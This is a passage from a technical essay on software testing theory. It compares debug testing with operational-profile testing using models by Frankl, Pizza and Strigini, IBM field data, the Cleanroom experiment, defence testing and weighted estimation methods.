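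Debug testers who divide the inputs into classes can do better than operational testers without any special skill at hitting failures. Suppose a debug tester runs the same number of tests in each of n classes, and one class contains the only failure region. Within that class, she draws inputs as they occur in use. If the class makes up less than 1/n of use, she tests it more often than an operational tester would, so debug testing is better. With the ten classes of parcels, she does better than the operational tester if the failures are in a foreign zone and worse if they are among domestic parcels.

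Chen and Yu's proof also extends to delivered reliability. Suppose an operational tester divides the inputs into classes, allocates tests in proportion to each class's share of *use*, and draws each class's tests from the operational profile within that class. By the same comparison of means, no failure region is more likely to survive than under plain operational testing. The expected θ therefore can't be higher, and it will usually be a little lower. This improvement takes little extra work for anyone who already has a profile.

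### The debugger's nightmare

With several regions, debug testing is certainly better if d is at least as large as q for every region and larger for some. Frankl and colleagues suspect that most people who trust debug testing have this situation in mind, and they call it a very strong assumption. They also describe a "debugger's nightmare", in which debug tests find many failures but seldom the ones that matter.

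Suppose a program has one large region with a q of 0.01 and a hundred small ones, each with a q of 0.000001. The debug tester finds all of them equally easy to hit, with a d of 0.005. At the start θ is 0.0101, and nearly all of it comes from the large region. The formulas give these results after 200 tests:

| | Debug testing | Operational testing |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of regions repaired | 64 | 0.9 |
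| Chance that the large region remains | 37% | 13% |
| Expected θ | 0.0037 | 0.0014 |

About half of the debug tester's first few tests fail, compared with about one in a hundred of the operational tester's. Debug testing does far better on the usual measure but leaves an expected θ about two and a half times as high as operational testing does, because only hitting the large region matters and operational tests are twice as likely to hit it.

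With these numbers, debug testing still removes 63% of θ, so Frankl and colleagues are too harsh when they write that this kind of debugging "really does no good at all". Debug testing would need about 389 tests to match the 200 operational ones, and the developers would have to make about 87 repairs instead of one. After about 920 tests of either kind, debug testing leaves the program more reliable. By then both methods have almost certainly removed the large region, but operational testing has removed very few of the hundred small ones.

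Debug testing can also get a lower usual score than operational testing and still leave the program more reliable. Frankl and colleagues give an example with 20 regions, each in its own class of inputs. One region has a q of 0.001 and is easy for the debug tester to find, with a d of 0.05 for a test in its class. The other 19 each have a q of 0.0001 and are very hard for her to find, with a d of 0.00001. If she spreads 400 tests equally over the classes, she has a 64% chance of finding a failure, against 69% for operational testing, but her expected θ is 0.00226, against 0.00250.

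The debug tester's advantage disappears at about 1,318 tests, when both methods give an expected θ of 0.00193. After 10,000 tests, operational testing has reduced the expected θ to 0.0007, while debug testing has left it at 0.0019 because it has probably found none of the 19 small regions. The authors admit that they had to adjust the numbers carefully to produce this case and that the difference is small. They think counting failures is more likely to mislead a debug tester than an operational tester, and the two examples support this view.

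### Where a debug tester should aim

If a debug tester can shift her attention between regions, how should she divide it? Frankl and colleagues fix the sum of the detection rates and look for the division that leaves the lowest expected θ. Moving a small amount of detection rate from region 1 to region 2 makes region 1 more likely to survive and region 2 less likely. The two effects cancel when

q1(1 − d1)^(T − 1) = q2(1 − d2)^(T − 1)

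The tester should therefore never make a small region easier to find than a larger one. If she can run only one test, she should aim it entirely at the largest region. As the number of tests grows, she should divide the chance of detection more equally among the regions, because she will almost certainly find the large ones anyway.

For example, suppose two regions have failure rates of 0.01 and 0.001, and the detection rates add up to 0.011, as they do in operational testing. With up to about 209 tests, the tester does best by aiming only at the larger region. After 100 tests, the expected θ is then 0.0043, slightly better than the 0.0046 from operational testing. With 1,000 tests, the best detection rates are about 0.0066 and 0.0044, and the expected θ is 0.000025. Operational testing leaves 0.00037, nearly 15 times as much.

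Operational testing is therefore not the best way to remove failures, even among methods that initially find the same number of failures per test. But to do better, the tester has to know roughly how large the regions are and where they lie. If all the regions are the same size, she can't do better, because operational testing already divides its detection rate equally among them.

### The chance of meeting a target

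A low expected θ is little help to a customer whose program turns out worse than average. Many customers set a limit on θ and want to know how likely the program is to meet it. Frankl and colleagues give an example with one large region, with a q of 0.01, and five small ones, each with a q of 0.001. θ is 0.015 before testing, and the target is 0.01 or less. To reach it, the tester must find either the large region or all five small ones.

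Each tester has six tests. The debug tester divides the inputs into six classes with one region in each and runs one test per class. Her test in the large region's class has only a 1% chance of hitting it, but she is good at finding the small regions. The four debug rows in this table differ only in how good she is:

| Method | Chance of finding a failure | Expected θ | Chance of θ ≤ 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
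| Operational testing | 0.087 | 0.0144 | 0.0585 |
| Debug: certain to find each small region | 1.000 | 0.0099 | 1.000 |
| Debug: 70% chance for each small region | 0.998 | 0.0114 | 0.176 |
| Debug: 50% chance for each small region | 0.969 | 0.0124 | 0.041 |
| Debug: certain for four, 1% for the fifth | 1.000 | 0.0109 | 0.020 |

These values come from recalculating the example. The copy of the paper in City University's repository lists an expected θ of 0.0010 for the debug tester who is certain to find every small region. That must be an error, because she has a 99% chance of leaving the large region in place, which makes θ 0.01.

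A tester who finds each small region half the time has remarkable intuition, because her detection rate for these regions is 500 times their failure rate. She is almost certain to find a failure, and she leaves a lower expected θ than the operational tester. But she is less likely to meet the target, because she has only one chance to hit the large region and the operational tester has six. If she misses it, she can meet the target only if all five of her attempts to find small regions succeed, which happens 3% of the time.

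Frankl and colleagues conclude that small departures from perfect debug testing can lead to severe losses. Their example shows this, but the result depends heavily on the target. Removing all five small regions brings θ to exactly 0.01, so a tester who misses one of them fails by the narrowest margin the model allows. If the target were 0.011, the debug tester who is certain to find four regions would always meet it, instead of 2% of the time. The tester with a 50% chance of finding each region would meet it 20% of the time, and the operational tester would still meet it 6% of the time. With either target, expected θ is a poor guide to the chance of meeting it.

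### Programs that differ from one another

The calculations so far assume a particular program with a particular set of failure regions, which nobody knows before testing. Pizza and Strigini (1998), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Testing Methods in Improving Programs*, start from a list of mistakes that developers might make. Each mistake has a certain probability of being in the program, independently of the others, and creates a failure region of a certain size. The set of failure regions that a testing method could find therefore varies from program to program.

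The main example has ten possible large regions, each with a q of 0.002 and a 10% chance of being present, and 20 possible small regions, each with a q of 0.00002 and a 90% chance of being present. An average program therefore has one large region and 18 small ones, and a θ of 0.00236. The debug tester finds every region equally easily, with a d of 0.000135, which lies between the two values of q.

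| Tests | Expected θ, operational | Expected θ, debug | Programs with a large region, operational | Programs with a large region, debug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00236 | 0.00236 | 65% | 65% |
| 8,192 | 0.00031 | 0.00078 | almost none | 29% |
| 16,384 | 0.00026 | 0.00026 | almost none | 10.5% |
| 32,768 | 0.00019 | 0.00003 | almost none | 1.2% |

After 16,384 tests, debug testing and operational testing leave the same average θ, but about one debug-tested program in ten still has a large failure region and fails nearly as often as an untested one. After 32,768 tests, debug testing leaves a much lower average θ, but 1.2% of its programs still fail that often. These programs account for about 85% of the remaining expected θ.

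Pizza and Strigini stress this bad tail, which would matter a great deal to someone buying a single safety-critical program. Their results also support a more favorable view of debug testing. After 32,768 debug tests, about 80% of programs have no failing inputs left, while after as many operational tests almost every program still has several small regions of failing inputs. A company that ships many programs of modest importance might well prefer the debug results.

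The tail is heavier if the mistakes come in clusters. Pizza and Strigini keep the averages the same but suppose that 10% of programs have all ten large regions and the rest have none. After 8,192 debug tests, 8.9% of programs still have at least two large regions, compared with 4.1% when the mistakes are independent. Operational testing leaves almost no such programs in either case. Operational tests hit each region in proportion to its size, so they tend to find the large ones without the tester knowing which programs have them.

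They also consider an "ideal" debugger who knows every region that could be present and can check for each with one test. She doesn't know how large the regions are or how likely each is to be present, so she checks them in random order. There are 10 possible large regions, each with a q of 0.08 and a 10% chance of being present, and 42 small ones, each with a q of 0.001 and a 50% chance. After 52 tests she is certain to have a perfect program, which operational testing can never guarantee.

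Her knowledge helps less than one would expect if she has to stop early. Her first test has a 42% chance of finding a failure, against 10% for an operational test, but the operational test reduces θ by more than three times as much on average. After 40 tests the two testers' expected values of θ are equal, but 21% of her programs still have a large region, compared with 3.5% of the operational tester's.

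Pizza and Strigini offer these results as conjectures from a few examples. Their main example assumes that debug testers find large regions no more easily than small ones, and they say there is no evidence that this or any other pattern is typical. If testers find large regions more easily, the bad tail shrinks. If debug testing is better than operational testing at finding every possible region, it no longer has this disadvantage.

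In the models, combining the two methods can also work better than using either alone. In the main example, if a team uses 3,000 of its 16,384 tests for operational testing and the rest for debug testing, the operational tests remove the large regions and the debug tests remove most of the small ones. The expected θ is then about 0.000056, compared with 0.00026 for either method alone, and only about 0.04% of programs still have a large region.

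In this model the order of the tests doesn't change the expected θ, because a region's chance of surviving is the product of its chances of surviving each set of tests. The order does matter for estimation, because if the team runs the operational tests last and sees no failures, the same 3,000 tests also support a claim, with 95% confidence, that the finished program's θ is below 0.001.

### How much depends on the assumptions

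Frankl and colleagues assume perfect repairs to keep the number of variables manageable. But real repairs can do damage, so the method that leads to more of them is riskier. In the nightmare example, suppose that one repair in a hundred creates a new region with a q of 0.01, and that the remaining tests don't find it. Each repair then adds 0.0001 to θ on average. The debug tester's 64 repairs add 0.0064, which brings her expected θ back to its starting value of 0.0101. The operational tester's single repair adds about 0.0001.

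A repair can also be too narrow. Frankl and colleagues note that a debugger who knows which class a failing test came from may find the problem faster, but may also fix it only for that class. This is a greater danger in debug testing, because a narrow repair after an operational failure fixes at least one input that users are likely to need. In the Zune routine, the debug tester's failing input was day 366, the last day of 1980. If a careless programmer adds a special case for that date alone, her tests all pass, but owners' players still hang on 31 December 2008. An operational tester can find the hang only on 31 December 2008, because that is the only failing date in his profile. Even a special case for that date fixes every failure that owners would have met during the four years.

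When regions overlap, early repairs reduce θ by less than the formulas predict. Suppose two regions each have a q of 0.01 and share inputs that make up 0.008 of use. The formulas count the shared inputs twice and give a θ of 0.02, but the true value is 0.012. Repairing one region reduces θ only to 0.01, because the shared inputs still fail for the other reason. If the tester reruns the failing input after the repair, as most do, she will often find the other region immediately. Both methods benefit from this, so overlap is less likely than bad repairs to change which method is better.

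Cost can easily change the ranking. In the nightmare example, debug testing matches operational testing if its tests cost about half as much and repairs are free. Pizza and Strigini expect costs to favor operational testing overall, because testers can automate more of it and it needs fewer repairs to reach a given θ. But automation requires an oracle that can check results as fast as the tests produce them. Hamlet and Taylor say that most programs have none, apart from special cases such as coding and decoding schemes, where the output should be the same as the input. In one large random test of a color printer's software, people had to compare the printed pages by eye with samples from similar printers. If someone has to check each result by hand, a team may only be able to run a few well-chosen debug tests.

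θ ignores severity. To include it, one can multiply each region's q by the harm that one of its failures does, leaving the chances of survival unchanged. Chen and colleagues cite a similar result by Tsoukalas and others for tests that find no failures: the best number of tests in a class is proportional to its share of use multiplied by the harm a failure there does. Hamlet and Taylor, otherwise critical of partition testing, call it the only way to look for catastrophic failures too rare to appear in random tests. In the nightmare example, debug testing leaves less expected harm after 200 tests if a failure in a small region is more than about 37 times as harmful as one in the large region.

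## Experiments and field records on conventional software

In the models, whether debug testing or operational-profile testing does better depends on how much failure regions differ in size and on whether debug testers find large regions more easily than small ones. The differences in size are fairly well known from field records, at least for large commercial products, but how size affects what debug testers find is still mostly guesswork.

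### How much failure rates differ

The best-known records come from IBM. Edward Adams examined every failure report for nine of the company's most widely used products, and in 1984 he published estimates of how often each defect would cause a failure for a user. According to *Taking Software Seriously* (Ladkin, 2005), customers submitted the reports between 1975 and 1980. A defect here is something IBM's programmers fixed, so it corresponds roughly to a failure region. Some defects would cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of use. Such rare failures are seen only because many people use the product. If 10,000 customers run a program all year, a defect of this kind will cause about two failures.

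Cobb and Mills give averages for the nine products:

| Years of use per failure | Share of defects | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 | 0.4% | 30.0% |

They label the middle column "failures", but its figures must be shares of defects, because weighting them by each group's failure rate gives the last column.

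The most troublesome defects cause failures over 3,000 times as often as the rarest. The two most frequent groups contain 1.4% of the defects and cause 53.7% of the failures, while the two rarest contain 61.6% and cause 2.9%. The nine products are surprisingly alike, with the rarest group holding between 31% and 35% of the defects in each. *Software reliability* describes a laboratory experiment, with repeated runs on independently generated inputs, in which failure rates also varied widely.

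With this mixture of defects, operational testing removes most of the failure rate with few repairs. Suppose a team starts with Adams's average mixture and perfectly repairs the defect behind every failure it meets. After ten years of representative use, which could be a month on 120 machines, it will have found about 5% of the defects and removed about 62% of the failure rate. After 100 years, it will have found 19% of the defects and removed 88% of the failure rate. A team that picked defects at random would have to repair 88% of them to get the same reduction.

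The same mixture explains why operational testing improves reliability more slowly as it continues. Littlewood and Strigini analysed failure data from testing a command and control system. After 40 failures and 6,380 units of running time, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units. After 130 failures and 74,364 units, nearly 12 times the running time, the estimate was 1,054 units, less than four times as long.

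Adams's records contain failure rates in use but no detection rates, so they can't show how debug testers would have done. Cobb and Mills instead assume that coverage tests find rare and frequent failures equally easily, and their 20-to-1 estimate in favor of usage testing depends on this assumption. Neither they nor Pizza and Strigini, who made a similar assumption, had evidence for it. The averages actually imply that the next fix from usage testing removes about 30 times as much of the failure rate as the next fix from coverage testing. This factor also compares fixes rather than hours of work, so it ignores the possibility that coverage tests produce many more fixes in the same time.

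The records weakly suggest that the assumption is too unfavorable to debug testing. All these defects had escaped IBM's own tests, and very few caused frequent failures. Perhaps IBM's testers were much better at catching defects that cause frequent failures than those that cause rare ones, though programmers may also make few mistakes that cause frequent failures.

### When a fix does more harm than good

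Frankl and colleagues assumed perfect repairs, but IBM's repairs sometimes introduced new faults. At least 15% of fixes create a new fault, according to earlier figures from Adams that Mills (1993) cites in *Zero-Defect Software*. Hatton (2001), in *Exploring the Role of Diagnosis in Software Failure*, puts the share at one in seven. Cobb and Mills say that most of the failures Adams traced came from attempts to fix an earlier failure, which is hard to reconcile with the 15% figure. If 15% of all fixes, including fixes of defects that earlier fixes introduced, create one new defect each, then only about 15% of all defects come from fixes. Those defects would have to cause failures unusually often to account for most of the failures.

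Even at the lower figure, a 15% chance of creating a new defect, repairing a rare defect can do more harm than good. The average defect on Adams's list causes one failure in about 118 years of use. If new defects resemble the old ones, the chance of creating one is as bad as a defect that causes one failure in about 790 years. Repairing a defect from either of the two rarest groups, which together contain over 60% of the defects, would therefore make the product slightly worse on average. This estimate is too pessimistic if retesting catches the worst of the new defects before customers receive the fix. Still, it agrees with Adams's advice that once a product had seen some hundreds of months of use, the typical user should deal with most newly found defects only when they caused trouble, instead of installing every fix in advance.

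That advice suits a customer with one computer. Hatton points out that modern consumer devices together build up years of running time very quickly, so a larger share of their faults will eventually cause failures. A defect that causes one failure per 5,000 years of running time, on average, will cause about 200 failures a year across a million devices that run all year. The manufacturer may therefore have reason to care about a defect that matters little to any single owner.

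### The Cleanroom experiment

Mills and his colleagues used Adams's figures to argue for Cleanroom. *Cleanroom software development* (Selby, Basili and Baker, 1986) reports an experiment with the method at the University of Maryland. Fifteen student teams, nearly all with three members, each had six weeks to write an electronic message system. The students had an average of 1.6 years of professional experience, and their programs were about 800 to 2,300 lines long.

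Ten teams from the 1982 course used Cleanroom. They could check syntax but not run their programs, so they relied on reading the code and reviewing it together. Five teams from the 1983 course ran and debugged their programs in the ordinary way. They estimated that they spent 61% of their checking time on testing and the rest on reviews.

All the teams submitted interim releases to an independent tester, Selby, who ran random user sessions and told the teams which sessions had failed. He had polled eleven experienced users of a university mail system to get an operational profile. He also ran 50 random sessions on each team's final release.

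| Average result | Cleanroom | Conventional | Significance level | Significance level without the one-person team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements met | 82.5% | 60.0% | 0.088 | 0.197 |
| Successful sessions, ignoring repeated failures | 92.5% | 80.8% | 0.055 | 0.128 |
| Successful sessions, counting every failure | 78.7% | 59.2% | 0.134 | 0.285 |

The significance level is the chance of a difference at least this large in Cleanroom's favor if the methods were equally good. None of these results meets the usual 5% standard. They look even weaker without one of the conventional "teams", a highly experienced programmer who worked alone and did rather badly.

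Selby and colleagues emphasize the second row, which excludes repeats of a failure within a release. The third row counts repeats and is the better guide to reliability, because a user who meets the same failure twice has had two failures. Its estimated θ is 0.21 per session for Cleanroom and 0.41 for the conventional teams. This gap is large, but the evidence for it is the weakest of the three rows.

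The experiment compares two ways of preparing a program for operational testing. It can't show whether operational or debug testing is better, because both groups received operational tests. Every Cleanroom team delivered all its planned releases, but only two of the five conventional teams did. Cleanroom teams averaged 4.1 releases and conventional teams 2.6, so the extra rounds of operational testing may explain part of the Cleanroom teams' lead. Some of the gap also came from unfinished work. Selby and colleagues say that conventional teams sometimes left out whole classes of functions, and debugging would not have helped a session that needed one of them.

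### Beizer's objection

Beizer's main complaint was that Cleanroom told developers to give up unit testing. Frankl and colleagues also quote his charge that it leads to "false confidence". The ten teams that couldn't run their code did at least as well as the others, but they should have done worse if unit testing were indispensable. However, three people can read a program of 1,300 lines several times in six weeks, which is impossible with a large product. An experiment on small programs also can't test whether Cleanroom's advantage grows with size, as Cobb and Mills expect. Their reason is that in a large system, a fix that makes one unit work often upsets the design of the whole.

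A few of the students who used Cleanroom shared Beizer's worry and said they didn't feel that their systems had been through a "full test". Selby and colleagues suggested adding methods that force testers to cover more of the requirements, design and code, which would bring back some of the testing that Cobb and Mills wanted to abolish.

Cleanroom's supporters also had records from larger projects. Cobb and Mills describe the 63,000 lines of software in IBM's Wheelwriter typewriter, which had millions of users and no reported failure in more than six years. However, they list only mathematical verification and inspections as the methods used on it, so its record is good evidence for careful review but not for giving up unit tests. Mills and colleagues describe a more direct comparison, an early project that used verification for about half of the product's functions and debugging for the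 rest. The verified half had a quarter of the errors and less than a tenth of the severe failures, an impressive result unless the team chose the easier half for verification.

Cobb and Mills report that a 12,000-line research project reached a certified reliability of 0.9978 after 989 test cases, which had revealed 36 failures. Supporting that figure with 95% confidence from failure-free tests alone would have required 1,361 tests after the last repair, more than the team ran in total. Cleanroom's usual procedure avoids this requirement by including the estimated effect of repairs. Mills and colleagues assume that the mean time to failure after c changes is M × R^c, where M is the starting value and R is the average improvement per change. They admit that nobody can know whether the estimates of M and R are right, and recommend treating the formula as part of the contract between supplier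 and customer. The formula may be a fair basis for a contract, but its result is weaker evidence of reliability than an unbroken run of successes on the final version.

Adams's figures also raise a problem for Cleanroom. Cobb and Mills reject coverage testing because it wastes effort on rare failures, but Cleanroom developers check code by mathematical argument, which doesn't target the frequent failures either. Hatton accepts that many faults found in code inspections would never cause a failure in practice, but he thinks inspections are unquestionably beneficial. If he is right, finding defects without regard to how the program is used can be worthwhile, perhaps because corrections are cheaper and safer before the program first runs. The same might be true of unit tests.

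The evidence doesn't support Beizer's charge of malpractice, at least for small programs and developers who review their work carefully. It doesn't justify a general ban on unit testing either.

### Experiments on coverage and combined testing

In experiments, researchers have seldom compared coverage methods by the reliability of the repaired program. Frankl and Weiss, and separately Mathur and Wong, scored each method by its chance of finding at least one failure. Other experimenters counted the faults that each method found. Frankl and colleagues call attempts to link coverage with the quality of the resulting software "at best preliminary".

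Measuring delivered reliability is much harder. The experimenter has to know which failures each set of tests reveals, what a programmer would do about them, and how often users would have met each one. This is manageable for a small program with seeded faults, which the experimenter puts in deliberately. She knows every fault and can estimate its failure rate by running the program on a large random sample of inputs. But as Bertolino and Strigini warned, seeded faults may be nothing like real ones. They also have to cause failures often enough for her tests to find them, which tends to exclude the kind of defect that makes up most of Adams's list.

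Large commercial products have real defects and real users, but nobody knows their true θ. Adams could list only the defects that customers had reported. A defect that causes a failure about once in 5,000 years of use can easily go unreported, so the true share of very rare defects was probably higher than a third.

Computer simulation avoids both problems, but it requires assuming the answer to the question about detection rates. In *Combining Operational and Debug Testing for Improving Reliability* (2013), Cotroneo, Pietrantuono and Russo studied how well operational testing works under different conditions and proposed a new approach to overcome its limits. They evaluated both strategies with probability calculations and simulation, and found that the new approach could deliver better reliability. Like Pizza and Strigini's model, this makes a mixed strategy more plausible, but it isn't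 independent evidence about the defects in real software. The next section covers some later methods that change the mixture as results come in.

### Defence systems and government IT

The US Department of Defense tests systems in two stages. In developmental testing, engineers look for design problems and correct them. In operational testing, the intended users operate the system in conditions as close to the field as safety allows, and the results help determine whether it goes into full production. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) compares the results of the two stages for 44 major Army systems from 1995 to 2004. For each system, both tests used some version of the mean time between failures and took place fairly close together in time.

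Reliability estimates from operational testing tended to be considerably lower. Some systems met their requirement in developmental testing and then missed it in operational testing. The National Research Council suggests four likely reasons:

- The users in developmental tests were more highly trained than typical soldiers.
- The tests left out enemy systems and countermeasures.
- The operators often knew the sequence of events in advance.
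- Simulations stood in for some of the system's functions.

Developmental tests were easier than real use in all four of these ways, so they made systems seem better than they were, although one might expect tests that look for failures to make them seem worse.

The comparison has two weaknesses as evidence about software. First, it covers whole systems, so much of the gap may come from hardware. Second, systems tend to move on to operational testing when their developmental results look good, and some of those results will have been lucky, so part of the gap would appear even if the two tests had identical conditions.

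The National Research Council advises against using operational testing for debugging. Design changes are very expensive at that stage and can create new problems, and operational tests are often too short to estimate reliability precisely. The Council recommends admitting a system to operational testing only when its estimated reliability under realistic conditions already meets the requirement. It also suggests making the last developmental test more like real use and adding operational tests of recently repaired parts.

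In *Information Technology (IT) System Reliability and Availability Testing*, Roltsch (2025) recommends a similar sequence for new IT systems. Automated scripts test each release during development, and a 25-hour run may contain as many transactions as 5,000 hours of normal use. Once the developers have debugged the last release, operational testing begins under realistic load. Roltsch advises against using only the figure from the debugged release to show that the system meets its requirement, because the defects that appear depend on the number of inputs and the stress on the system. He cites HealthCare.gov, the US health insurance website, which crashed on its first day in 2013 with only a few thousand users.

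He does allow testers to use the earlier figure as a starting estimate for the operational test. The methods he compares shorten testing by 40% to 60%, and some rely on this kind of prior information. If the starting estimate is too optimistic, as developmental results were for many Army systems, a shortened test can pass a system that a full-length test would have rejected.

Fast automated tests can also miss failures that depend on elapsed time. In 1991 a Patriot missile battery failed to intercept a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers. The battery had been running for over 100 hours, and the error in its tracking calculation grew for as long as it stayed on. A 25-hour test would have ended far too early to reveal this failure, however many transactions it contained.

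Other defects are intermittent, so the same input data causes a failure only some of the time. Such defects made up between 20% and 40% of the software defects in an analysis of NASA missions that Roltsch cites. For these defects, timing and the state of the machine count as part of the input, so a debug tester who tries a suspicious case once and sees it pass has tested only one of many inputs that look the same to her.

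## Weighted samples: estimating reliability from tests chosen to find failures

None of the experiments or field records shows how to estimate θ from a count of debug failures. Statisticians have a method for this, but it works only if the tester picks inputs at random and knows the probability of each pick. The tester then weights each failure by how common its input is in use, relative to how common it is in the tests.

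### Weighting each failure

The postage program from the section on probability theory shows how this works. A tenth of the tester's 1,000 parcels had zero weight and another tenth had two address labels, so about 100 tests failed on each version. Suppose she had drawn the parcels at random with these probabilities. Zero-weight parcels are one in a million in use but one in ten in her tests, so each failure on the first version should count as 0.000001/0.1, or 0.00001 of a failure. A hundred of these in 1,000 tests give an estimate of 0.000001, which is the first version's θ. Parcels with two labels make up 30% of use, so each failure on the second version should count as 0.3/0.1, or 3 failures, and the estimate is 0.3, which is also correct.

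In general, the tester draws each input t with probability V(t). A failing test scores Q(t)/V(t), a successful one scores 0, and her estimate is the average score. The expected score of one test is

the sum of V(t) × Q(t)/V(t) over all failing inputs t = the sum of Q(t) over all failing inputs t = θ

so the estimate is unbiased, like the plain failure share in operational testing. Statisticians call this method importance sampling.

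V(t) cancels only if it isn't zero, so V must be positive for every failing input that can occur in use. The third version of the postage program failed on every parcel over 20 kilograms. If the tester never draws such a parcel, her estimate stays at 0 however many tests she runs. She doesn't know in advance which inputs fail, so she has to give every input that can occur in use some chance of selection. The simplest way is to draw a fixed share of the tests from the operational profile, Q. If half of them come from Q, V(t) is at least half of Q(t), so no failure has a weight above 2.

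### How precise the estimate is

The variance of the estimate after n tests is

(the sum of Q(t)²/V(t) over all failing inputs − θ²) / n

When V equals Q, this variance becomes θ(1 − θ)/n, the variance of the plain failure share. It falls to zero if V is Q(t)/θ on the failing inputs and zero everywhere else, but choosing that V requires already knowing every failing input. A tester with good guesses about which inputs fail can get part of the reduction.

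Suppose the first Zune tester suspects the first and last days of each year. She draws half of her tests from the eight such dates in the player's four years of service and the other half from all 1,461 days. This makes 31 December 2008, the date that hangs the player, about 92 times as likely in her tests as in use. In 100 tests she can expect about six hangs, and she counts each as about 0.011 of a failure to correct for this. Her estimate has a standard deviation of 0.00026, against a true θ of 0.00068. An operational tester would need about 9,800 tests to be as precise.

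If her suspicion is wrong and the routine instead hangs on an ordinary day in May, she needs about twice as many tests as the operational tester, because only half of hers follow the profile. If only 1% did, she would need about 100 times as many as the operational tester.

### Many failures in a rare group

A tester can also use stratified estimation, which means dividing the inputs into groups, sampling inputs within each group as they occur in use, and weighting each group's failure rate by its share of use. Suppose a chatbot's developers separate ordinary requests from adversarial-style ones, which are written to provoke a failure and make up 0.1% of use. They run 500 tests in each group, and the chatbot fails 100 of the adversarial-style tests and none of the ordinary ones.

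The raw failure rate is 100 in 1,000, or 10%. The weighted estimate is 0.001 × 0.2 + 0.999 × 0 = 0.0002, or 0.02%. Red teams would report the 20% failure rate in the adversarial group as an attack success rate, but it adds only 0.0002 to the estimate of θ because that group has a weight of 0.001.

The estimate of 0.02% is much less precise than the usual formula suggests. The formula gives a 95% margin of error of about 0.0035 percentage points, because a group without failures shows no variation. But 500 clean tests show only, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 0.6% of ordinary requests fail. Ordinary requests make up nearly all use, so θ could be 30 times the estimate. The developers would need about 15,000 clean tests on ordinary requests to lower that bound to 0.02%.

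The developers would have had a better bound from ordinary operational testing. If ordinary requests never fail, 1,000 operational tests have an 82% chance of producing no failures, and the bound on θ would then be 0.3%. The developers used half of their tests on a group that hardly affects θ, which doubled their uncertainty about the group that determines it.

The best division of the tests minimizes the variance of the estimate. A group with a share w of use and a failure rate p that receives m tests adds w²p(1 − p)/m to this variance, so the total is lowest when m is proportional to w√(p(1 − p)). Even if only one ordinary request in 10,000 fails, the ordinary group should therefore get about 96% of the tests, whereas a team trying to find failures would run most of its tests outside that group.

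### Searches without known probabilities

Most debug testing has no V. The first Zune tester tried day 366 because she had read the code, and nobody can say how likely she was to notice the relevant comparison in it or what she might have tried instead. Even if she finds out how often that input occurs in use, she can't tell how much of θ comes from inputs she never thought of.

Adaptive searches use earlier results to choose later tests. These tests can still be weighted if the search calculates the probability of each possible next test before it picks one. Fuzzers, which run a program on automatically generated inputs, usually can't do this. A typical fuzzer makes random changes to earlier inputs and keeps the changed inputs that reach new code. The same input can arise from many earlier inputs through many changes, so its probability is a sum over all these routes, and the sum changes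 whenever the fuzzer keeps another input. The fuzzer may also have almost no chance of generating many of the inputs that users send.

Marcel Böhme has proposed another way to learn from such searches, which Li, Cao and colleagues (2019) mention briefly in *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*. He treats testing as the discovery of species and uses statistics from ecology. An ecologist who has caught many species only once should expect to find more new ones. After n independent draws, the chance that the next one brings a new species is about f/n, where f is the number of species seen exactly once. This is because a species with probability p appears exactly once with probability np(1 − p)^(n − 1). Summing this over all species and dividing by n gives the chance that a draw brings a species that n − 1 other draws missed.

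For a fuzzer, a species might be a path through the code. If a million random inputs have reached 50 paths exactly once, the next input has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of reaching a new path. If the program hasn't failed yet, and any failure would count as a new path, the chance that the next input causes a failure, called the residual risk, is no higher than that. This estimate applies to inputs that the fuzzer generates, which may be very different from what users send. It also assumes that the fuzzer draws inputs from a fixed distribution, which an adaptive fuzzer does not do.

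The same arithmetic is more useful in operational testing, where the species can be failure regions. It estimates almost exactly the sum of q(1 − q)^T, which is the expected θ after T tests and perfect repairs. If 10,000 operational tests hit 12 regions, four of them only once, the repaired program should have a θ of about 4/10,000, or 0.0004. This estimate requires no new tests, but it is rough because it depends on a count of four, and it assumes that the repairs are perfect.

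### Measuring each region after a repair

Researchers have also designed tests that combine the two methods. Li and Malaiya (1994), in *On input profile selection for software testing*, analysed which test profile suits which goal. They recommend testing only the most heavily used kinds of input when time or money is short, and spreading tests evenly over all kinds when the software must be ultra-reliable. This agrees with what Frankl and colleagues later found about where a debug tester should aim. Li and Malaiya still require an operational profile for measuring reliability.

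Mitchell and Zeil proposed a way around this requirement in *A Reliability Model Combining Representative and Directed Testing* (1996). Testing starts with operational tests, while failures are frequent, and later switches to debug tests. Whenever a debug test reveals a fault, the programmers estimate how often it would cause failures in use, and this estimate doesn't depend on how they found the fault.

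*A Software Reliability Model Combining Representative and Directed Testing* (Mitchell, 2001) describes several ways to obtain this figure. The programmers can work out which inputs trigger the fault and look up their frequency in the operational profile. They can run the program on representative inputs with and without the repair and count how often the outputs differ. Or they can multiply three probabilities: that a typical use executes the faulty code, that the code then corrupts the program's data, and that the corruption reaches the output. If these are 2%, 50% and 10%, the fault has a failure rate of 0.001.

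These measurements cover only the faults the team has found. To estimate the rest, Mitchell assumes that debug tests reveal the faults with the highest failure rates in use. He fits a distribution to the rates measured so far, uses it to estimate the rates of the remaining faults, and adds those estimates up.

Mitchell admits that this assumption probably doesn't hold exactly, but he considers it closer to the truth than Cobb and Mills's assumption that a failure's frequency in use makes no difference. He says the choice of tests directly affects only whether the faulty code runs. Whether it then corrupts data, and whether the corruption shows, depends largely on the program. This is a plausible reason to expect some agreement between debug tests and use, but a single large region that debug tests tend to miss, as in the debugger's nightmare, would make the estimate far too optimistic.

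Mitchell tried the method on an existing system with 13 known faults. Two caused failures only in the first hour after the program started. Testers restarted it all the time, while users restarted it a few times a year, so these failures looked much more common in testing than they were in use. Measuring each fault separately avoided this error. With the mixed method, the models needed about half as many test cases as with operational testing alone. Mitchell's own model did no better than three older ones he had adapted to use the same measurements, so the saving came from the mixed tests and not from his way of extrapolating to unseen faults. Li, Zhang and Lu (2010) later extended his model and suggested that failure rates tend to follow a lognormal distribution, in which a few are far larger than the rest.

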